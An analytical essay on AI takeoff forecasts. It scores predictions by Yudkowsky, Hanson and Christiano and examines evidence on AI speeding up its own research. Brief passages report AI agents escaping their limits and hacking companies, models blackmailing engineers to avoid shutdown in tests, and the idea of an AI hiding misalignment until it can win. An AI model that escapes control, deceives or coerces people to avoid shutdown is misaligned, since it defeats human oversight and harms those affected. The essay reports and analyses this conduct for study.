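*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* lists takeoff speeds, attitudes to prosaic alignment, and standards of debate as separate sources of the dispute. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* therefore seems to have oversimplified in suggesting that people who agreed about takeoff speed wouldn't have much left to disagree about. Whether takeoff is fast or slow, weak systems may not have the flaws that matter in strong ones.

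| | Weaker systems show the important flaws | The important flaws stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | Developers fix flaws over several generations | Many companies release AI with flaws nobody has noticed |
| Sudden takeoff | Developers know the flaws but have little time to fix them | The first dangerous AI fails without warning |

Christiano mostly expected the top left of the table, and Yudkowsky the bottom right. Christiano also worried about the top right, which is compatible with everything he said about economic growth. His diamond in the vault example shows how a flaw could stay hidden however fast or slow takeoff is.

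### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published on 16 September 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that if the big AI companies build AI smarter than humans at everything, life on Earth will end. Transformer's *Book Review* describes three parts, which explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, tell a story of how an AI might take over, and set out what people should do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to agree to a worldwide halt instead of proposing a pivotal act by one company.

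Critics objected most to how certain the book was. In *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Collier found the book more accessible than the two men's earlier work but significantly less coherent, with premises they hadn't fully explained. A commenter who took Collier's side in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* argued that AI will keep improving until someone builds superintelligence, so the people who have to align it will probably live in a very different world from ours, which affects their chances. The commenter thought the book's case was perhaps plausible without some radical discontinuity, but couldn't see how it could be certain.

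This is the strongest criticism of the book, because it uses Christiano's view of takeoff to challenge the title's claim that everyone dies, without assuming that alignment is easy. A review in Lawfare reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. It listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares left open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

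The philosopher William MacAskill also thought the book claimed too much. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book by arguing that people can hardly be more than 90 percent confident that everything that has to go right will, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill correctly answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10 percent chance, but a 10 percent chance of extinction would still be a strong reason to slow down.

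In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence. They had a stake in the question, since critics were telling them that their own AI company's work would destroy the world. Still, Yudkowsky's argument is hard to test in advance, because an AI that was waiting until it could win would behave as well as an aligned one.

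*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book came out. It reports that AI agents began to escape their limits inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. By this account, they hacked other companies in July, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents tricked people. The review also says that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and that outsiders learned in August that things had been much worse than OpenAI had first implied.

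These incidents support each side on a different point. Misaligned behaviour appeared in systems too weak to kill everyone, and researchers could study it, as Christiano had expected. But agents were loose for weeks before the public heard about it, so an early warning didn't lead to a quick correction. The incidents can't show whether the problems of much stronger systems will also appear early.

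### Alignment training in 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. In an earlier study, Anthropic had put AI models from across the industry into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so on that test.

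The researchers experimented on older Claude models to find out which kinds of training helped. In one experiment, the model learned to give good advice to users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or escaping oversight. Its own misbehaviour on the blackmail test then fell to about zero, even though in that test the model itself faced the dilemma. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

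That last finding looks a lot like the local patches Yudkowsky predicted. The others show that developers can sometimes do better than patches, and that they can learn how by trial and error on models that aren't dangerous, as Christiano said. But the experiment didn't test the step that worries Yudkowsky most, because the new situations were no more dangerous than those in training and the model was no more capable. A test score also can't show whether a model's goals have changed or it has only learned which answers people approve of.

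## Whose forecasts held up?

Most of what Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano argued about hasn't happened yet, but each also made smaller forecasts that events have since tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong post, scores the forecasts in the 700-page debate ebook by whose readers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. It puts Hanson slightly ahead. Clear forecasts were hard to find, and a reviewer of the post remarked that if people are still arguing about whether a prediction came true, it may have been too vague to test. The table includes only claims that have a date and are worded so that they could be proven wrong.

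| Who and when | Claim | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | Brain emulations are slightly more likely than other AI to come first | Wrong so far |
| Hanson, 2008 | AI will be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database, well before it can use ordinary writing | Wrong |
| Hanson, 2008 | AI designs will converge and projects will share parts | Right |
| Hanson, 2011 | A mind's power comes mostly from its accumulated content | Partly right |
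| Hanson, 2016 | The AI boom "must soon bust" | Wrong, though he attached a condition |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI projects will find it hard to share what they learn | Wrong so far |
| Yudkowsky, 2011 | Real AI will probably come from a small group, not a large industry | Wrong for today's leading systems |
| Christiano, 2016 | Known methods have a better than 10 percent chance of producing human-level AI | Looks far likelier than that |
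| Both, 2022 | AI wins olympiad gold by 2025: Yudkowsky over 16 percent, Christiano 8 percent | It happened |
| Christiano, 2022 | AI solves the hardest olympiad problem by 2025: 4 percent | It didn't happen |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One AI outgrows the world within weeks or hours | Untested |
| Hanson, 2008 | The next growth mode doubles output every week to every month | Untested |
| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Untested |

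### The 2008 and 2011 debates

Hanson only mildly preferred emulations and put wide ranges on both dates, so being wrong should count only slightly against him. He was more definite about Cyc. Douglas Lenat, who had written Eurisko, started Cyc because he thought programs learned slowly for lack of knowledge. His staff typed in facts by hand, in a notation that a program could reason with. Hanson called the result spectacular and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English name in the database with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. He thought it might still be able to count, but would have no knowledge of the real world. Yudkowsky's clearest win is that language models now learn from ordinary writing and don't need Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had allowed that Cyc might hold too little information or store it in the wrong form.

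This disagreement rested on a larger one about why minds are powerful. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city has plenty of design faults, but few people would move to a better-planned one built in the desert, because a city is good because of all the people in it doing particular things. He thought a brain was likewise good mainly because of what it contained. Yudkowsky answered with his usual example of chimpanzees and concluded that a small difference in architecture must matter a great deal.

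Language models partly support each view. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists more contributors to the data than to the architecture. This fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But a fairly simple network learned this content from raw text, and Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

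Hanson's forecasts held up best on whether AI projects would share their advances. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which exchange genes only among their own members. Hanson had argued in 2008 that most technologies start out in many forms and then settle on one, as cars did after the steam-powered ones disappeared. AI has settled on neural networks, mostly of one type, the transformer. Engineers adapt language models to handle images and reuse one network's internal representations in another. They can also average the weights of two image generators descended from the same model and get a sensible blend. Yudkowsky was writing about trades between AIs, and people are making these trades, but the gains still spread from project to project.

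Yudkowsky also expected a few ideas to matter more than hardware. In 2011 he guessed that AI needed "about ten more insights", and later in the same debate he suggested that one or two might be enough for a program in a basement to outcompete the world. His own institute had hoped to write such a program. Events came closer to Hanson's view that year that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously". The deep learning boom is usually dated to 2012, when AlexNet's developers ran their image-recognition network on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger than earlier ones. The computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020.

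The number of insights is harder to score, because two competing descriptions of GPT-4 could both be true. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which sounds like Hanson's view of innovation. A LessWrong commenter answered that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of hacks that later turn out to be unnecessary, and expected a simple program with at most two new ideas to match GPT-4 within three years.

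### Did Yudkowsky bet against neural networks?

In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky complained that people had been selling neural networks as the revolutionary new idea for thirty years, while the networks had also been "failing" to produce real AI. He was plainly unimpressed by neural networks, as most people were in 2008, but he was criticizing the marketing, and he added that the record by itself supported no conclusion. He didn't predict that neural networks would fail, though critics often cite the post as a failed forecast. One reader remembers him doubting them in a Facebook group some years later, but that recollection is too vague to score.

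Yudkowsky has admitted to being surprised, writing in September 2021 that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He counts this in his own favour, because he had defended general architectures while Hanson expected AI to need many specialized parts, and events went further towards generality than he had. This is fair but incomplete. In the same period, he said he could now imagine developers scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without any recursive self-improvement, and he found it more plausible that AI might stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence. In 2008 he had called that kind of outcome a keyhole, meaning that it was unlikely, so the surprise moved him closer to Christiano as well as further from Hanson.

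Memories of the debates are not a reliable record of who said what. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", so they must design cars with general machinery. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the ebook did not find this argument.

### The boom that was supposed to bust

In December 2016 Hanson published *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, which compares deep learning to an invention that suits only the very largest pipes. Such an invention allows impressive demonstrations, but it is worth less than one that makes all pipes cheaper, because most of the value of pipes is in small ones. Hanson had heard from people in the business that most firms asking for advanced AI only needed linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, on tidier data. He concluded that deep learning couldn't "remake the world economy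 in two decades" and that, to the extent that the boom rested on such hopes, it "must soon bust".

He held to this for some years. In the 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he said that the AI boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones from the outside. *Another AI winter*, a LessWrong post from about that time, attributes to him a prediction that DeepMind's staff would shrink by 20 percent within a year, though a correction in the post says this wasn't exactly his forecast.

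Hanson said that huge new revenues across many kinds of use and much higher share prices would prove him wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Hanson expected a bust "soon", and ten years without one is too long to fit that word, though his condition about hopes partly excuses him. His claim about two decades runs until 2036 and could still prove right, because AI has had no large effect on total output or employment so far.

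### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from records of human games. It used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used a single network and started with only the rules. At each turn it searched ahead, which usually produced a better move than the network's first guess. It then trained the network to predict the search's moves and each game's winner, so that the next search started from better guesses. After three days of playing against itself it was better than any human, and it went on to become the strongest version of AlphaGo yet.

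Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a stronger player without using any of it. He understood Hanson to say that accumulated knowledge of this kind would keep AI from gaining ability quickly. One laboratory had also moved far ahead with a simple design, without buying components from a large market of specialized suppliers. And within two years, without any self-improvement, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so good that DeepMind was losing interest.

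Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI. He also said he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such fast progress, so he was interpreting AlphaGo Zero afterwards rather than forecasting it.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that a single simple tool could be superhuman at a task. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression predicts better than people in many fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. The debate was about whether one small system could outgrow the whole world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and he thought that would take very complicated combinations of many tools. Finding one more gave him little evidence about how many were needed. He estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

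Hanson was right that a game with fixed rules is weak evidence about an economy. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated video game, needed human games to get started, and language models in effect need human text. But a reader of his reply said in advance that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would push them towards Yudkowsky. The GPT models look a good deal like that. They are better evidence against Hanson's complicated combinations than AlphaGo Zero was, and his estimate of "centuries" now looks like the weakest in the exchange.

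### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on only one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction site Manifold, records the wording. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%" probability to an AI meeting the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. Christiano first thought 2025 was out of reach, but after looking up past problems and medal thresholds he settled on 8 percent for a gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the human time limits.

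Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He defined this in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). He was more confident about this forecast because a medal can depend on luck. He thought a program could reach gold in some years by grinding through geometry, inequalities and other problems that suit machines. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem.

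The 2025 contest took place in Australia in July. Experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the contest's own graders marked Google's. Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem and therefore the hardest by Christiano's rule.

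Yudkowsky won by the standard Christiano set on the Manifold page before the contest. Christiano wrote there that he would concede if there was a credible public announcement of a gold under these conditions, and that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

The size of the win depends on how likely each man had said it was:

evidence if AI wins gold = log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

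One bit doubles the odds. If you had trusted the two men equally, you should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Without a gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84:

evidence if AI doesn't win gold = log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Christiano worked out these stakes himself but later withdrew the two-to-one figure as advice, since neither of them had thought very hard about the olympiad. He invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number and get more credit if he was right, but Yudkowsky didn't. Yudkowsky's 16 percent left up to an 84 percent chance of no gold, so although his forecast was closer than Christiano's, he hadn't predicted the result either.

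The research group Epoch AI doubted that the medals showed much. Its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 50 means brutal.

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Solved by the AIs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
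| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

A normal contest has two hard problems, but this one had a single extremely hard one. Google's specialized system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and in May 2025 a Google language model had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad. So the five solved problems were easier than ones AI had already solved, and the sixth was much harder. The solutions weren't very inventive. People solve problem 1 by noticing that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, because each had one chance to submit and produced five complete proofs.

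This argument is sound about what people following the field could learn in July 2025. It is a weaker reason to discount Yudkowsky's win, because the forecasts dated from early 2022 and most of the progress that Epoch AI took for granted came between those dates. Christiano said before the contest that public progress in mathematics since the forecasts had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought he had misjudged the problems because they were in his own field, and people tend to overestimate how hard their own field is for machines. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, so the unsolved sixth problem didn't mark a lasting limit.

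Christiano also wrote in 2022 that a gold medal for AI would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40, and his chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. He said he would move in the same direction, but less far, if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened. By the time of his 2026 forecast for superintelligence, his view on timing had shifted much further than a medal could explain.

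### Smooth but faster than expected

Christiano's larger bet, on known methods, has gone well so far. Todd lists four sources of recent progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power when they answer, and building agents around them. All four were still working in late 2026. None needed the new theory of intelligence that some people at MIRI had thought necessary, though superintelligence might yet require one.

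Whether progress has been smooth depends on the measure. Todd found that many AI measures follow a steady trend, which became steeper in 2024, but that hardly anyone used it to predict dates correctly. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve something like a Millennium problem until about 2054. This counts against the hope that smooth progress would give clear warning. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that such curves don't show when the important abilities will arrive, and in mathematics they mostly didn't.

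World output, Christiano's own measure, has barely begun to test his forecast. It has lately grown by around 3 percent a year, or less than 13 percent over four years, which is far short of a doubling. Nor has AI caused a year of 10 percent growth, which Yudkowsky said would look to him like the start of Christiano's scenario. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Hanson all expected ordinary growth at this stage, so the figures don't favour any of them.

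Christiano also offered a bet on economic growth. He gave a 25 percent chance that, before 2045, the world would have four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent that he and Yudkowsky both attributed to automation. Christiano found the terms unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

The central disagreement about takeoff also remains unsettled. OpenAI and Google reached the same olympiad score in the same month, and a much smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs. This fits Hanson and Christiano's expectation that many projects would advance together. But Yudkowsky forecast that one project would race ahead once AI could do AI research as well as people can, and a mathematics contest can't show whether the others would still keep up then.

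## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Yudkowsky's 2008 case for a sudden takeoff depended on how much an AI would gain by working on its own design, and he had no figures for that. Researchers have since modeled the question, and the answer depends mainly on one number. In 2026 AI companies also began to release data on how much their models speed up the companies' own research, but the results vary widely between companies.

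### A model of AI improving AI

The number *r* is how many times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Software here means everything that determines how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research, and every doubling of software doubles the research it does in a day.

If *r* is 1, total effort must double for the software to double. The second doubling then needs twice as much work as the first, but AI now works twice as fast, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 2, effort has to grow only 1.41-fold (the square root of two) to double the software. Each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the one before, at twice the speed, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, effort must quadruple each time, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In general,

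time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for software to improve about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | About 1,000 years |

When *r* is 2, the total approaches 41 months, when the formula gives infinitely efficient software. Real software must reach some limit before then. The model also assumes that *r* stays constant, that nobody has to wait for a new AI system to finish training, and that the supply of computers doesn't grow.

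Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which gave about three years from partial to full automation, included better chips, rising spending on computers, and AI that does only part of the research. Forethought, a research organisation, later studied the software loop alone. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds computing power fixed and examines how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, whether progress then speeds up or slows down, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

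In 2025 Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means an *r* above 1. The evidence for that is thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it, but the data on research inputs and the resulting progress are very imperfect.

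### Researchers need computers too

Many economists doubt the model because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If there were far more researchers than computers to run their tests, even brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, quotes:

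software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With an exponent of 0.55 and fixed computing power, doubling the labour speeds up progress by only about 46 percent. In the model, *r* would then have to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, before each doubling took less time than the last. Even an *r* of 2 would shorten the doublings only slightly, from 12 months to 11.6 and then 11.2.

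Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need in the past, so the same computers could run more and more of them. That helps only with experiments that researchers can run at a smaller scale. Some ideas may work only in very large models, and Davidson accepts in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that progress might be much slower if developers couldn't keep training larger models.

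### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence on any of this except the companies' own statements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day, but added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain.

Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed around fifteen employees and looked at training, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

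The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain this. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably contributed in late 2025.

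The result depends on how it is calculated. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

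METR reported that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon, and METR saw no shortage of data or computing power that would stop the acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

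### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is employed by METR but didn't work on the report.

An AI's overall ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well its algorithms use that power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall ability to improve twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments keeps growing as it did before, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guessed that AI must now be making Anthropic's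 researchers about ten times as fast.

Her figure means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This is a bigger gain than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because a team of ten spends a good deal of its time coordinating and so gets much less than ten times as much done.

Anthropic's staff had similarly said in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra thought the agreement was surprisingly good, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks such figures are absurdly high. He had earlier used a sevenfold speed-up to explain METR's result. Using Greenblatt's formula, he then calculated that a speed-up of that size would mean Anthropic would rather lose 91 percent of its computing power for experiments than give up its best models (7^(0.55/0.45) is about 11, and one eleventh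 is 9 percent). It would also rather lose 98 percent of its researchers.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent.

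That comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the question leaves out whatever it contributed. Tadepalli himself expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. But people are more likely to think carefully about what they would give up than about a number in a staff poll, and Cotra's tenfold figure depends on METR's estimate being right.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

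METR ruled out computing power for training as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli noticed that it hadn't ruled out computing power for experiments. He calculates that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He thinks it almost certainly did grow faster than usual, because a company has a strong reason to give more computers to researchers who have become more productive. After accounting for this, he estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

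If Anthropic bought those computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is also partly responsible for the purchase. But the supply of computers is fixed in the software model, so a speed-up that needed more of them is weaker evidence that software alone could set off an intelligence explosion.

Another explanation is that Anthropic caught up with an older improvement. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, nostalgebraist argues, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did originally,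 but each company's pace has doubled only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the faster progress it found on three of four measures to reasoning models.

This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, but fits less well with METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration a year later. Anthropic removed the evidence for that judgment.

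Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and the company credited its latest model's unusually good results to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

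Google's report describes the company as of October, so both statements could be true if things changed quickly. The two companies may also measure different things. Either way, AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve noticeably faster.

### Forecasts after the report

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the project's forecasts had barely changed.

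METR's report changed that within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is close to the 1.72 that results from counting only 80 percent of METR's extra 0.9. This speedup came five months earlier than in the scenario, and even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of reaching it by November at less than 4 percent.

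They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of such an AI before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

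The group used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gave the middle of 2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and a somewhat later date when they also required a smaller speed-up in May. Several of these methods rely on Anthropic's figures for its own models and staff, so if those figures are misleading, most of the forecasts will be wrong together.

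Davidson was more careful about what METR had shown. He split the feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, so AI will probably take over AI research sooner. He changed his mind less about the second. If the pace doubled without a matching rise in computing power, that would count against economists who expected an immediate bottleneck, but computing power could still run short later. He thinks an explosion after full automation has become more likely but "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast, and he doesn't think people could cope with that.

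Christiano was more alarmed. In his November interview with Patel, he said that the risk of AI taking over within a year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if companies went ahead at full speed. He wanted them to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, a company that saw its AI going wrong partway through an intelligence explosion wouldn't be able to stop, because China might already have stolen the same system. He also thought that no existing method, on its own, had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

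Christiano gave his interview with Dwarkesh Patel as a private citizen, not as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

### The skeptics

The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. METR estimates how long a task AI can do, measured by the time a person would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside the companies. Extending the benchmark trend to September 2026 suggests that the best AI should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that the figure for actual work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at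 Google, which is 133 and 177 times shorter.

Some of that gap comes from comparing the companies' models with a trend for the best models. When Naam matches each model with its own benchmark scores, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still very large. He had very little data from Anthropic, so he can't show that METR was wrong about that company. An AI that fails at many long tasks can also still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot. But his figures are a strong reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of what AI can do at work.

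Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR studied only AI research. A company might automate that and still lack the data to make AI superhuman in other fields. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that training data has recently improved mostly through better filtering and better ways to generate artificial examples, and that machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields. If so, automated researchers could do it too. This is plausible for text, but it is harder to see how filtering would supply the results of laboratory experiments that nobody has run.

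Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo later in November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-only explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He didn't deny that the feedback exists, but he saw too little evidence that it would continue through many tenfold improvements. Both thought that even the lower figure was high enough to need a plan.

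### Fast software and slow factories

Some of this disagreement is about what happens after AI can do the research. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, written in February, Cotra (2026) suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

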